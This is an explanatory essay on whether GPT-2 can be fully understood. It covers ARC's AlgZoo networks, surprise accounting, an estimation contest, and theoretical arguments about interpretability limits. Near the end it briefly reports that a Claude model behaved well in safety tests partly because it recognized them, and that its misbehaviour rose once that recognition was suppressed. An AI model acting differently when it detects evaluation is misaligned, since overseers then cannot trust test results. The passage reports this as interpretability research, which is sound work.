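Another approach is to start with a readable model and see how a dense copy represents its parts. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time, though its weights are not sparse. A language model given short descriptions of the neurons could tell examples that activated a neuron from those that didn't 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. When they trained a smaller dense MLP to imitate the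 sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test transcoders and sparse autoencoders against a known answer. They gave both methods the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the directions that the model's neurons write to had an average similarity of 0.71 to the closest transcoder feature and 0.47 to the closest autoencoder feature. Both methods therefore missed much of the structure even under favourable conditions, and researchers have no known answer to check against for GPT-2.

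## Networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters tested for full understanding

GPT-2 may be too large a network to start with. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task that follows an exact rule. ARC meant it as a test for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. It thought researchers had put too much work into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. The largest network in the collection that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC worked hard on one with 432 parameters but did not manage to understand it.

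AlgZoo includes some transformers, but the three networks that ARC describes in detail are not transformers. They are recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and use the same weights at every step. Their task is to find the position of the second-largest number. For the list 3, 9, 5, 7, the right answer is the fourth position. At each step, the network combines the next number, x, with the current activity of its neurons, h:

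new h = ReLU(A h + B x)

A and B contain weights, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. After the last number, a third set of weights, C, converts h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

### Two tests of an explanation

In ARC's view, explaining such a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, deduced from its structure rather than from examples. If the network chooses among ten positions, "10% accurate" is already a mechanistic estimate, but a very crude one.

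ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to a network's parts. If two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 inputs, a researcher has to derive any general correlation from the weights instead of assuming it.

This strictness comes from ARC's interest in disasters too rare to show up in testing. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model whose output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the risk only by watching for catastrophes would take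 about 10¹⁸ samples.

The more practical of ARC's two tests compares a mechanistic estimate with one made by running the network on random inputs. Given the same amount of computation, the mechanistic estimate's average squared error should be no larger.

The stricter test is surprise accounting, which ARC introduced in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024). It measures in bits how surprising a result is once someone has explained it:

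total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads, or 256 bits. A partial explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit, and about 106 bits of surprise remain, for a total of 107. A better explanation is that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always TRUE. Confirming this takes 23 yes-or-no checks and leaves nothing unexplained, so the total is 23 bits.

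ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise, in bits, is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. Picking out one network in a million, for example, takes about 20 bits of optimization. A lookup table is a good enough explanation if the network has memorized unrelated facts and no other explanation has less total surprise. The count depends on what the alternatives were, so the OR gate counts as 1 bit only if an AND gate was the only alternative.

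### Ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks has two neurons and reads two numbers, so finding the second-largest means finding the smaller one. The network gets about one in 13,000 pairs wrong.

ARC built a perfect version by hand after analysing the trained one. All its weights are 1 or −1. Once it has read both numbers, one neuron holds the second number minus the first, the other holds the first minus the second, and ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero. The active neuron therefore shows which number is smaller. For the pair 3 and 5, the neurons' activity goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0). The scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the first.

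The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights do not match so exactly. ARC looked at the score of the second position minus the score of the first, which always has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers. This should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are always positive, but they depend on which neurons ReLU has switched off. If each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at zero, and the coefficients are constant within each wedge.

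In four of the wedges, the larger coefficient is on the side that guarantees the right answer. The other two contain the line where the numbers are equal. In those two wedges, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). If the two coefficients were equal, the network would never be wrong. The mismatch tilts the boundary between its two answers slightly off the line, and the network gets every pair in the gap wrong. The gap covers one part in 2π × 2,048 of the plane, or about 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured error rate.

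This took a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to be as precise. ARC also added up the surprise:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the four in A is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients match to one part in 2¹¹ in each of the other two | 22 |
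| What is still surprising afterwards | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization that went into the network, because training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal. But ARC did not measure the optimization separately, so even with ten parameters, the verdict of full understanding is partly a judgement.

### From 10 parameters to 32

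The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC could no longer justify checking every region one by one, so it looked for approximate symmetries, which allow one check to cover several regions. Its two estimates of the accuracy used different amounts of computation and were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it was for the smaller one. A version of the network that ARC built by hand was 99.99% accurate.

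Checking regions cannot work for much longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The explanation would soon contain more bits than the weights, and the size of the weights is an upper limit on the optimization. It would also take longer to compute than testing the network.

### The 432-parameter network

The third network has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. ARC looked for groups of neurons with few strong connections to the rest and worked out approximately what five neurons do. The table shows how these neurons would respond to a list that begins 3, 1, 4, 2 if their weights, which are close to round numbers, were exactly those numbers.

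| Number just read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 shows how much the latest number exceeds it by. At each step, the network adds the two to get the new largest number. Neuron 7 shows how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 ignores the number before that.

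These comparisons can reveal the second-largest number. After the 2 in the last row, neuron 7 implies that the largest number so far is 4, and neuron 6 implies that it would be 3 without the number just before the 2. That number was therefore the 4, and the second-largest is 3. ARC extended this idea and hand-built a network that calculates the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It needs 22 neurons and is 99% accurate.

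The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it must work at least partly differently from the handmade version, and ARC could not match most of its neurons to those in that version. Most of the 11 unexplained neurons also have many strong connections, which makes them hard to study in small groups. ARC's descriptions of the other five are only approximate, and their errors become more significant for the more complicated neurons. ARC has not worked out how these errors affect the result.

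ARC therefore cannot derive the 95.3% figure from its descriptions. It challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy from the weights as efficiently as sampling does. The method also has to work on average for versions of the network with noise added to the weights, since a single estimate could be right by luck. ARC said it would consider success a major research breakthrough.

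Sampling is hard to beat here because running the network takes so little computation. One list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so testing 1,000 random lists takes under three million, and the result is typically within 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy. A mechanistic method would have to be at least that accurate with the same amount of computation.

### Partial solutions from readers

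At least two readers of ARC's post tried to explain the network. One found a formula for the activity of four neurons, based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. It accounted for 99% of the variation overall, and about 95% for some kinds of list. But the reader only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern, and had not looked at most of the other neurons or at how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

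Keane, another reader, described how the network reads out the position of the second-largest number. The neurons' activity follows a spiral as the list goes on, and the angle along the spiral indicates when that number appeared. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after it. Another commenter asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons stay active at each step, so that the remaining steps reduce to a single matrix. But each combination of positions for the two largest numbers needs its own matrix, 90 in all, and Keane was not sure this was what ARC had asked for.

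These readers explained more of the network than ARC had, but nobody appears to have met the challenge by December 2026. Several months after releasing AlgZoo, ARC still said good estimates for trained networks were difficult "even for tiny models".

### A contest on random networks

That remark comes from *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), which launched a contest about untrained networks. Contestants receive the random weights of an MLP and must estimate its average output over random inputs within a fixed computing budget. They can use any method, including sampling.

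ARC reasons that trained networks keep much of the messiness of random ones and add structure to it. If researchers could handle that messiness, they could try to adapt their methods at each step of training. This would address the approximation errors that ARC ran into with its 432-parameter network.

Some averages can be calculated without sampling. If a ReLU neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. ARC's method passes a description of how the neurons' values are distributed from one layer to the next. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reported that this method was more accurate than sampling for networks with many neurons per layer, but the method fails as the number of layers grows.

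In Phase 1 of the contest, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), a notice from AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest. The blogger jamesrahenry, a security engineer who took part, wrote that another team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the exact value and found that the method would still have placed only about fifth. The organizers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give formula methods a better chance. Submissions closed in October.

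The contest is based on what ARC calls the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that for any type of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling. ARC had also hoped to prove that a mechanistic method can always do strictly better. This would have helped with the missing definition, because an AI system could have searched for mechanistic methods by looking for ones that beat sampling by the required margin. But on 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to this stronger claim, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, but ARC still has only an informal definition of its central term.

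### What 432 parameters imply about 124 million

GPT-2 small has about 290,000 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network that ARC failed to fully understand. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC calls fully understanding these small networks "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding language models.

This does not strictly follow. A transformer that finds the second-largest number might use a different method, which researchers could understand without knowing how a 16-neuron recurrent network does it. Smaller networks also aren't always easier to read. When Gao and colleagues made their sparse transformers larger without adding nonzero weights, the circuits became smaller. The modular addition network has about 500 times as many parameters as ARC's, yet researchers can explain much more about how it works. A 16-neuron network may be hard to read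 partly because it has to fit its whole computation into so few neurons.

Critics can also object that ARC asks for more than most people mean by understanding. It would be odd to say that someone who knows every rule of a board game doesn't understand it just because they find it quicker to estimate the average length of a game by playing it many times. But people already know all of GPT-2's rules in this sense, since they can carry out every step of its arithmetic. If that isn't enough, some further test is needed, and ARC's has the advantage of using a number that an explanation can get wrong.

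The test also shows a weakness in ARC's account of leave-one-out maximums, which sounds like a good explanation and led to a network that works. That network makes mistakes on 1% of lists, while the trained one makes mistakes on almost 5%, so the account does not explain most of the trained network's errors. The name circuit in GPT-2 small had the same problem, usually giving the right name where the model gave the wrong one.

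A stronger objection is that passing ARC's tests would not mean any person understood GPT-2. Neyman and colleagues contrast the "partial, human understanding" that most interpretability research aims for with their own goal of "full, algorithmic understanding". They expect neural networks to be too complex for people to understand fully, and an explanation could be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. GPT-2 small's weights contain about 4 billion bits, at 32 bits each, and this is the upper limit on the optimization that selected them. Under surprise accounting, an explanation could therefore fill hundreds of megabytes and still pass. ARC says "interpretability" may not be the right word for its work.

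The failure at 432 parameters is therefore better evidence about ARC's kind of understanding than about human understanding. It shows that nobody yet has a general way to turn partial descriptions of a trained network into a precise account of its performance, even when the network is tiny, the task follows an exact rule and the inputs are random numbers.

The evidence from language models is limited. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes tests on transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling, but not as well as the best methods that only ran the models. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and its inputs are ordinary text. According to Winer, ARC's plan still needs a way to handle such real-world inputs.

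## Arguments that GPT-2 is beyond complete human comprehension, and the replies

ARC's failure with 432 parameters may only mean that the field is young. But some researchers argue that people could never completely understand a large neural network, however long they worked on it. Most of them are thinking of much bigger models, so their arguments don't always apply to GPT-2.

### The size of the model

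Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers want a description of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for a person to keep in mind, and that these two goals are incompatible. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in 2018 about software that recognizes pedestrians, arguing that if simple rules could do it, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

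A summary can cover the main patterns but loses the edge cases. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, much of a model's complexity handles cases where no simple rule works, and these are often the cases where a model does something dangerous.

GPT-2 is small by this standard. The weights of GPT-2 small take up about half a gigabyte, which is 1/2,000 of a terabyte but 500,000 times the size of a one-kilobyte paragraph. The table shows how long it would take just to read the weights at one per second.

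| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 124 million | about 1.5 billion |
| One reader, without a break | 4 years | 49 years |
| One reader, eight hours a day | 12 years | about 150 years |
| 1,000 readers, eight hours a day | 4 days | about 54 days |

One person could read every parameter of GPT-2 small within a career, but would remember almost none of them and learn very little from the numbers alone.

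Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes the intuition about size by proving that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A program shorter than that cannot match the model on every input, because the model's complexity would then be lower by definition. Rao also shows that programs of at most k bits can describe at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions, so a one-kilobyte paragraph can pick out only a tiny share of the functions that GPT-2 small's 4 billion bits can represent.

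But the limit is the length of the shortest program, not the size of the weights file. Nobody knows how much the two differ for GPT-2, because no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. For the network that adds modulo 113, the difference is huge, because a few lines of trigonometry reproduce nearly everything it does. As one would expect from Rao's theorem, the formulas don't match the network's scores exactly, but few people would call the network incomprehensible for that reason.

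Rao also proves that explanations can be much simpler if they only have to be accurate for some inputs. For functions that change smoothly, the complexity an explanation needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, but much more slowly as the permitted error shrinks. The theorem therefore rules out an explanation of GPT-2 that is exact, covers every input and is much simpler than the model, but not one that is slightly inexact, or one that is long and well organized.

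Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a reason to expect that trained networks can be compressed. A model can only handle new data by using regularities it found in its training data, and regularities make data compressible. GPT-2 writes sensible sentences that appear nowhere on the web, so it must have learned some regularities. This suggests that a shorter description of GPT-2 exists, but not that it would fit into a paragraph.

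An explanation of GPT-2 shouldn't have to fit in a paragraph. No engineer knows every line of a large operating system, but teams can maintain one because each engineer knows a few parts well and relies on short descriptions of the others. With enough people and good summaries, half a gigabyte is not an absurd amount of material to understand.

Programmers design software so that one team can ignore another team's code, but nobody designed GPT-2 that way, which makes it hard to understand. Most of its attention heads seem to do several unrelated jobs, and some compensate when others are missing. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often behave much as before even when researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that researchers learn less from single components than from how the components are organized. They argue that AI researchers should start from patterns of activity across many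 neurons, just as meteorologists predict the weather without tracing molecules.

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts part of this in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* but finds hope in the same kind of example. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without knowing how the crystals in its steel vibrate, because the small scale affects the large one only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. Physicists call this scale separation. Vaintrob thinks neural networks may have it too, with induction heads and name circuits at one level, grammar or chess positions at another, and perhaps something like logic above that. Each level would then have its own short description, and only a handful of high-level behaviours might matter for any one token.

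If that is right, people could divide up the work on GPT-2. But Vaintrob offers this as a plausible story, not a prediction, and he thinks that understanding a model completely, down to its neurons, is "neither likely nor desirable".

### The detail that GPT-2 took from its data

In a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Rohin Shah objected to Leo Gao that "reality is very detailed, AIs inherit a lot of that detail", and that no person can hold all of it in mind. GPT-2 learned from its training data which cities belong to which countries, which first names are common, how links to pictures begin, and many other details. Shah's objection would apply even if GPT-2 were neatly organized.

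Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made a similar argument in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, a few months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Their example was balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so they can't be compressed.

Lillicrap and Kording also compared tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules in the right order will never lose. Go needs so many rules that nobody knows the number, and a player who has learned any small set of them can still improve a great deal by learning more. People have tried for centuries to condense Go into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording expected a system with broad abilities to be even harder to compress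 than one that plays Go. They named GPT-2 among the models that no existing method explained well.

They advised understanding the training procedure instead, since programmers can write it in under 100 lines of code. This has some appeal for GPT-2, whose design and training take only a few pages to describe. But *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) points out that such a recipe is less compact than it looks, because it also requires the data. GPT-2's data was 40 gigabytes of text, about 80 times the size of GPT-2 small's weights. The recipe also leaves out things many people want to know, such as which heads determine whether the model predicts "Mary" or "John". Models trained with the same recipe can use different heads for this.

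A better reply is that people can understand a system without memorizing its contents. A librarian knows how the catalogue works and can find any book without having read them all. Someone could similarly know how GPT-2 retrieves capital cities and check the weights to see what it retrieves for Poland. Elhage and colleagues said they understood their one-layer models in this way. On this view, a person who knew every kind of mechanism in GPT-2 and could look up the rest would understand it fully.

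Shah anticipated this reply. He argued that answering even a single question perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model makes the answer wrong. Suppose a researcher has found the MLP that retrieves "Warsaw" and claims that GPT-2 will always prefer "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland. An unexamined neuron might favour "Kraków" when the text is about the fifteenth century. To rule this out, the researcher would need to know something about every component in the model, because they cannot look up the relevant neuron without knowing where to look.

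The proofs by Gross and colleagues limit how much harm unexamined parts could do, without requiring a person to know every detail. But the proofs that relied on a whole explanation gave weak guarantees even for one-layer networks. So Shah's objection is convincing about perfect answers. Current methods can't provide even fairly good guarantees for GPT-2.

Shah also considered a weaker goal, in which a person's answers would be much more reliable than those from other methods but would not be proven. He became less optimistic about this goal because negative heads and self-repair make it hard in practice to say what any one component contributes. He also wondered why anyone would still call it ambitious. Still, Shah supports most of the research that Gao describes. He mainly dislikes setting a goal that is probably impossible.

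In the same discussion, a mathematician asked whether researchers might one day have a good explanation for every small region of the data but none for the whole. GPT-2's circuits already look a little like this, because each one applies to a certain kind of prompt. Such a collection could still amount to full understanding if researchers also knew which explanations apply to a given text and how they combine, but so far they know neither.

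### Rice's theorem and 10⁴⁸¹⁴ inputs

Critics of interpretability sometimes say that mathematics rules out complete understanding. They cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the number 7. According to the theorem, no general procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The basic obstacle is that some programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which ones.

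The argument from Rice's theorem fails for GPT-2, which always stops. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 and carries out a fixed amount of arithmetic. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that when a program has a limit on its steps and its possible states, a procedure can decide questions about its behavior by trying every case. Letting GPT-2 write a long text doesn't change this, since each new token depends only on the last 1,024. If it always picks the most likely token, it must eventually start repeating itself. The theorem is also about procedures that work for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from understanding one particular program, and engineers regularly prove that important software does what it should.

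The same distinction between idealized and real systems appears in research on transformers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a program can always determine if any input makes a transformer give a certain output. They showed that no program can do this for some idealized transformers that accept inputs of any length. A program can do it if the input length is limited, or if the transformer stores each number with a fixed number of bits. GPT-2 has both restrictions. The paper is about encoders, in which tokens can also receive information from later ones, but a program can answer the question for GPT-2 as well by trying every input.

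In practice, though, nobody could ever try them all. The number of full-length inputs is

50,257¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁴⁸¹⁴

At 10,000 prompts per second, testing every two-token prompt would take about three days, and testing every three-token prompt would take about 400 years. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tested a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang, they would have covered fewer than 10¹¹⁶ prompts. Sälzer and colleagues also proved that no shortcut is fast in every case. Even with fixed-width numbers, the worst cases take exponentially long.

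The alternative is to reason about many inputs at once, as ARC did with the six wedges of its ten-parameter network. GPT-2's inputs might fall into groups too, but nobody knows whether there are few enough groups for people to analyze.

### The difficulty of finding circuits

A better argument than Rice's theorem is that a good explanation may exist but be too hard to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) examined this for MLPs in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One problem they studied is finding a circuit, with at most a given number of neurons, that produces the same output as the whole network on a given input. They proved that this is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked in every case would also solve many well-known problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

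GPT-2 small has too many possible circuits to try them all. Its 36,864 neurons form about 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷ different sets. Working with whole attention heads reduces the number only to about 2 × 10⁴³. In one of their searches, He and colleagues could try every subset only because they had first narrowed the choice to 14 heads.

Adolfi and colleagues found that it remains hard to find a small circuit even when the network has few layers. No fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size, unless a whole family of problems believed to be hard turns out to be easy. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the answer, or a small set to patch. Finding a circuit that works on every possible input, rather than one known input, appears to be harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits often pass tests on one set of prompts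 and fail elsewhere.

Some related questions are easy. A program can quickly find neurons that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another. It can also quickly find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. If the program removes neurons from the network one at a time, some removal must break it, because the whole network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, although it may still contain thousands of useless neurons. According to the paper, popular search programs, such as the one that found GPT-2's pronoun circuit, are good at finding these circuits, which may be why their results are often useful but rarely minimal.

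These proofs are about the worst case. They show that no fast method can work for every network, but they don't show that GPT-2 is one of the hard cases. Finding the best possible weights for a neural network is also NP-hard, yet training routinely finds good ones. Trained networks may also have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against this. People also may not need to find the smallest circuit.

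Vaintrob accepts that someone could use cryptography to hide a behaviour in a small network so well that nobody could ever find it, but he argues that trained networks are not such worst cases. Training works by small improvements, so it can only produce what a network can learn in this way, and he thinks such systems are very unlikely to be perfectly encrypted. This seems especially plausible for GPT-2, because it was trained only to predict text and nobody was trying to hide anything.

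### Several explanations for one network

Researchers can also find too many explanations. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, A and B, each of which is either on or off. It should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is on. Inside, four neurons detect "only A", "only B", "at least one" and "both", each with an activity of 1 or 0. The network calculates

total = ½(only A + only B) + ½(at least one − both)

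and answers "yes" if the total is above ¼.

One researcher disables the last two neurons. The total is now ½ when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so the network still gives the right answer every time. The researcher concludes that the network works by checking two separate cases. Another researcher disables the first two neurons, also gets the right answer every time, and concludes that the network counts inputs and makes an exception for two. Each circuit is faithful on all possible inputs, but they share no neurons and carry out different procedures.

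*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers can also find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour in a language model, depending on how they do the analysis. The paper calls this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It also points out that many methods can only find procedures that someone has thought of in advance, and that researchers usually assume each part of a network performs a single operation.

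In the tiny network, each researcher correctly describes one procedure but mistakes it for the whole mechanism. A complete explanation would include both procedures and the fact that the network adds their results. Finding several good circuits therefore doesn't make complete understanding impossible, but a circuit's success isn't evidence that it is complete. Here, the researchers could have noticed that the total was only half its normal value. Such signs are harder to interpret in GPT-2, where components also compensate for one another.

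Other differences between explanations don't matter. In any of GPT-2's attention heads, rotating the queries and keys together in their 64 dimensions doesn't change how much the head attends to any token. Each query or key can therefore be described by infinitely many equally correct lists of 64 numbers, just as a grid can be placed on a map in many ways. Researchers avoid the problem by describing the head's QK matrix, which the rotation doesn't change.

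It would be more troubling if two explanations of the whole model predicted every experiment equally well but disagreed about what the model represents. Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem, since two of them can describe the same activity with different features. Faced with two such explanations of GPT-2, researchers would have to choose the simpler or more useful one. But this would not put GPT-2 beyond human comprehension. Physicists can calculate a pendulum's swing from forces or from energy, and having both methods doesn't mean they understand pendulums less. People would, however, have to give up the idea that there is one true list of GPT-2's features or circuits.

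### Many small adjustments with no concept behind them

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that GPT-2 has mechanisms a person could grasp one at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott call this "just that: an assumption". They describe AI models as complex systems, in which a huge number of parts have weak effects on one another. Similarly, a driver often can't say why they picked one parking space over the one beside it, because many slight influences contributed to the choice.

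Much of GPT-2 might consist of weak influences on which token comes next. One weight might make "flour" slightly more likely in texts that look like recipes, and another might do so after certain adjectives. Suppose 100 adjustments each add 0.05 to the score of the right token. Together they multiply its odds against competing tokens by about 148, but removing any one of them changes those odds by only about 5%. A researcher who disabled components one at a time would find nothing important. A researcher who tried to describe each adjustment would get a long list of faint tendencies, none matching an idea that people have a word for.

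This would explain why GPT-4 did so badly at labelling the neurons in GPT-2 XL. But superposition would also make neurons hard to label, and if that is the cause, better methods might still find clear concepts.

Physicists deal with huge numbers of small effects by averaging. Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict what the gas will do. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this works for brains, because each brain cell may be unique and its connections may preserve traces of experiences from long ago, whereas the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose all trace of their past. Their reason also applies to neural networks. Averaging over GPT-2's neurons, for example, would erase the difference between information about Warsaw and information about Beijing.

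Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view, that neural networks contain explanations researchers can extract. The best evidence for this in GPT-2 is that some parts, such as the induction heads and head 10.7, have functions that researchers can describe, although nobody knows how much of the rest of the model does.

GPT-2 could well be a mixture of a limited number of real mechanisms and a very long tail of small adjustments. A person could then understand the mechanisms individually, but the tail only in general terms, as statistical tendencies learned from its data. Whether that counts as full understanding depends on the standard. A lookup table for the tail might be enough under ARC's surprise accounting, while Gao's tests would require descriptions good enough to replace the tail.

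### General grounds for optimism

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the claim that interpretability can't succeed in any meaningful sense. He writes that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists aren't giving up. Researchers can record all of GPT-2's activity, repeat any run exactly and change any part, which no biologist can do with an animal. But people designed only GPT-2's architecture and training, and researchers want to understand the network that training produced. Biologists also don't claim to understand any animal completely, so the comparison is a reason to expect progress on GPT-2 but not complete understanding.

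Vaintrob's case is also deliberately modest. He was answering people who think interpretability will almost certainly fail to make AI safer, so he only needed to describe one plausible way it might succeed. He doesn't consider any of his stories more than 50% likely. Someone could accept everything he says and still think nobody will ever fully understand GPT-2.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, thinks it is "very likely to be true" that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, an idea the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes this as the first of two bets on which ARC's plan depends. For example, someone who simulates billiard balls might be surprised to find that they tend to gather on one side of the table. Christiano says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually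 understood the cause well enough for their analysis to match the results. He thinks neural networks are more complex, but sees no reason why they should be different in kind.

The second bet is that people can find these explanations, because explaining something is not much harder than discovering it. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of patterns by hand and generally managed to explain them by hand. Training discovers far more complicated patterns by adjusting weights automatically, so a similar automatic search might explain them. Christiano puts the odds of this at "still less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary. Those goals include explaining the most advanced models under time pressure, so the figure isn't an estimate for GPT-2, which is much smaller and will not change.

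Much past experience supports the first bet, although mathematicians and physicists may remember the patterns they explained better than those they gave up on. The second has much less support, since ARC can't yet explain even the small networks in AlgZoo. One reader said the second bet sounded like a bet that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. Christiano answered that the bet might well fail, but for other reasons. Adolfi and colleagues proved their hardness results for methods that must work on any network, whereas ARC needs a method that works on networks produced by training. ARC is also willing to use about as much computation to explain a network as to train it.

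Even if both bets succeed, people might not understand the explanations. Another reader asked Christiano what an explanation of a chess program would look like. He replied that it should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games, and should help find positions in which the program fails. But it "would definitely not let you explain the rules of chess to a human". With this kind of explanation for GPT-2, people could get accurate answers to questions, but they would be relying on another system they don't understand.

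## Research priorities, AI assistants and forecasts

Even if people could fully understand GPT-2, someone would still have to do the research. In December 2025, leading researchers publicly disagreed about whether such work should be a priority.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and had earlier explained the modular addition network, had already said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. Under the new approach, pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and find a measurable task on today's models to stand in for it. They try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

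The team's main example was a test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in Anthropic's safety tests, partly because it had become good at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction related to this recognition, and subtracted it, which raised the rate of misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%. They did this without knowing in detail how the model recognizes a test, and sparse autoencoders gave no better results than this simple comparison.

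The DeepMind team was also disappointed with the field's progress, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved their scores, but could not tell how much the improvement mattered, because nobody knew how small the remaining error had to be. Some of the obstacles it listed, such as superposition and self-repair, also affect work on GPT-2. Others are new, because recent models reason at length and use tools. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially valued results within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives soon.

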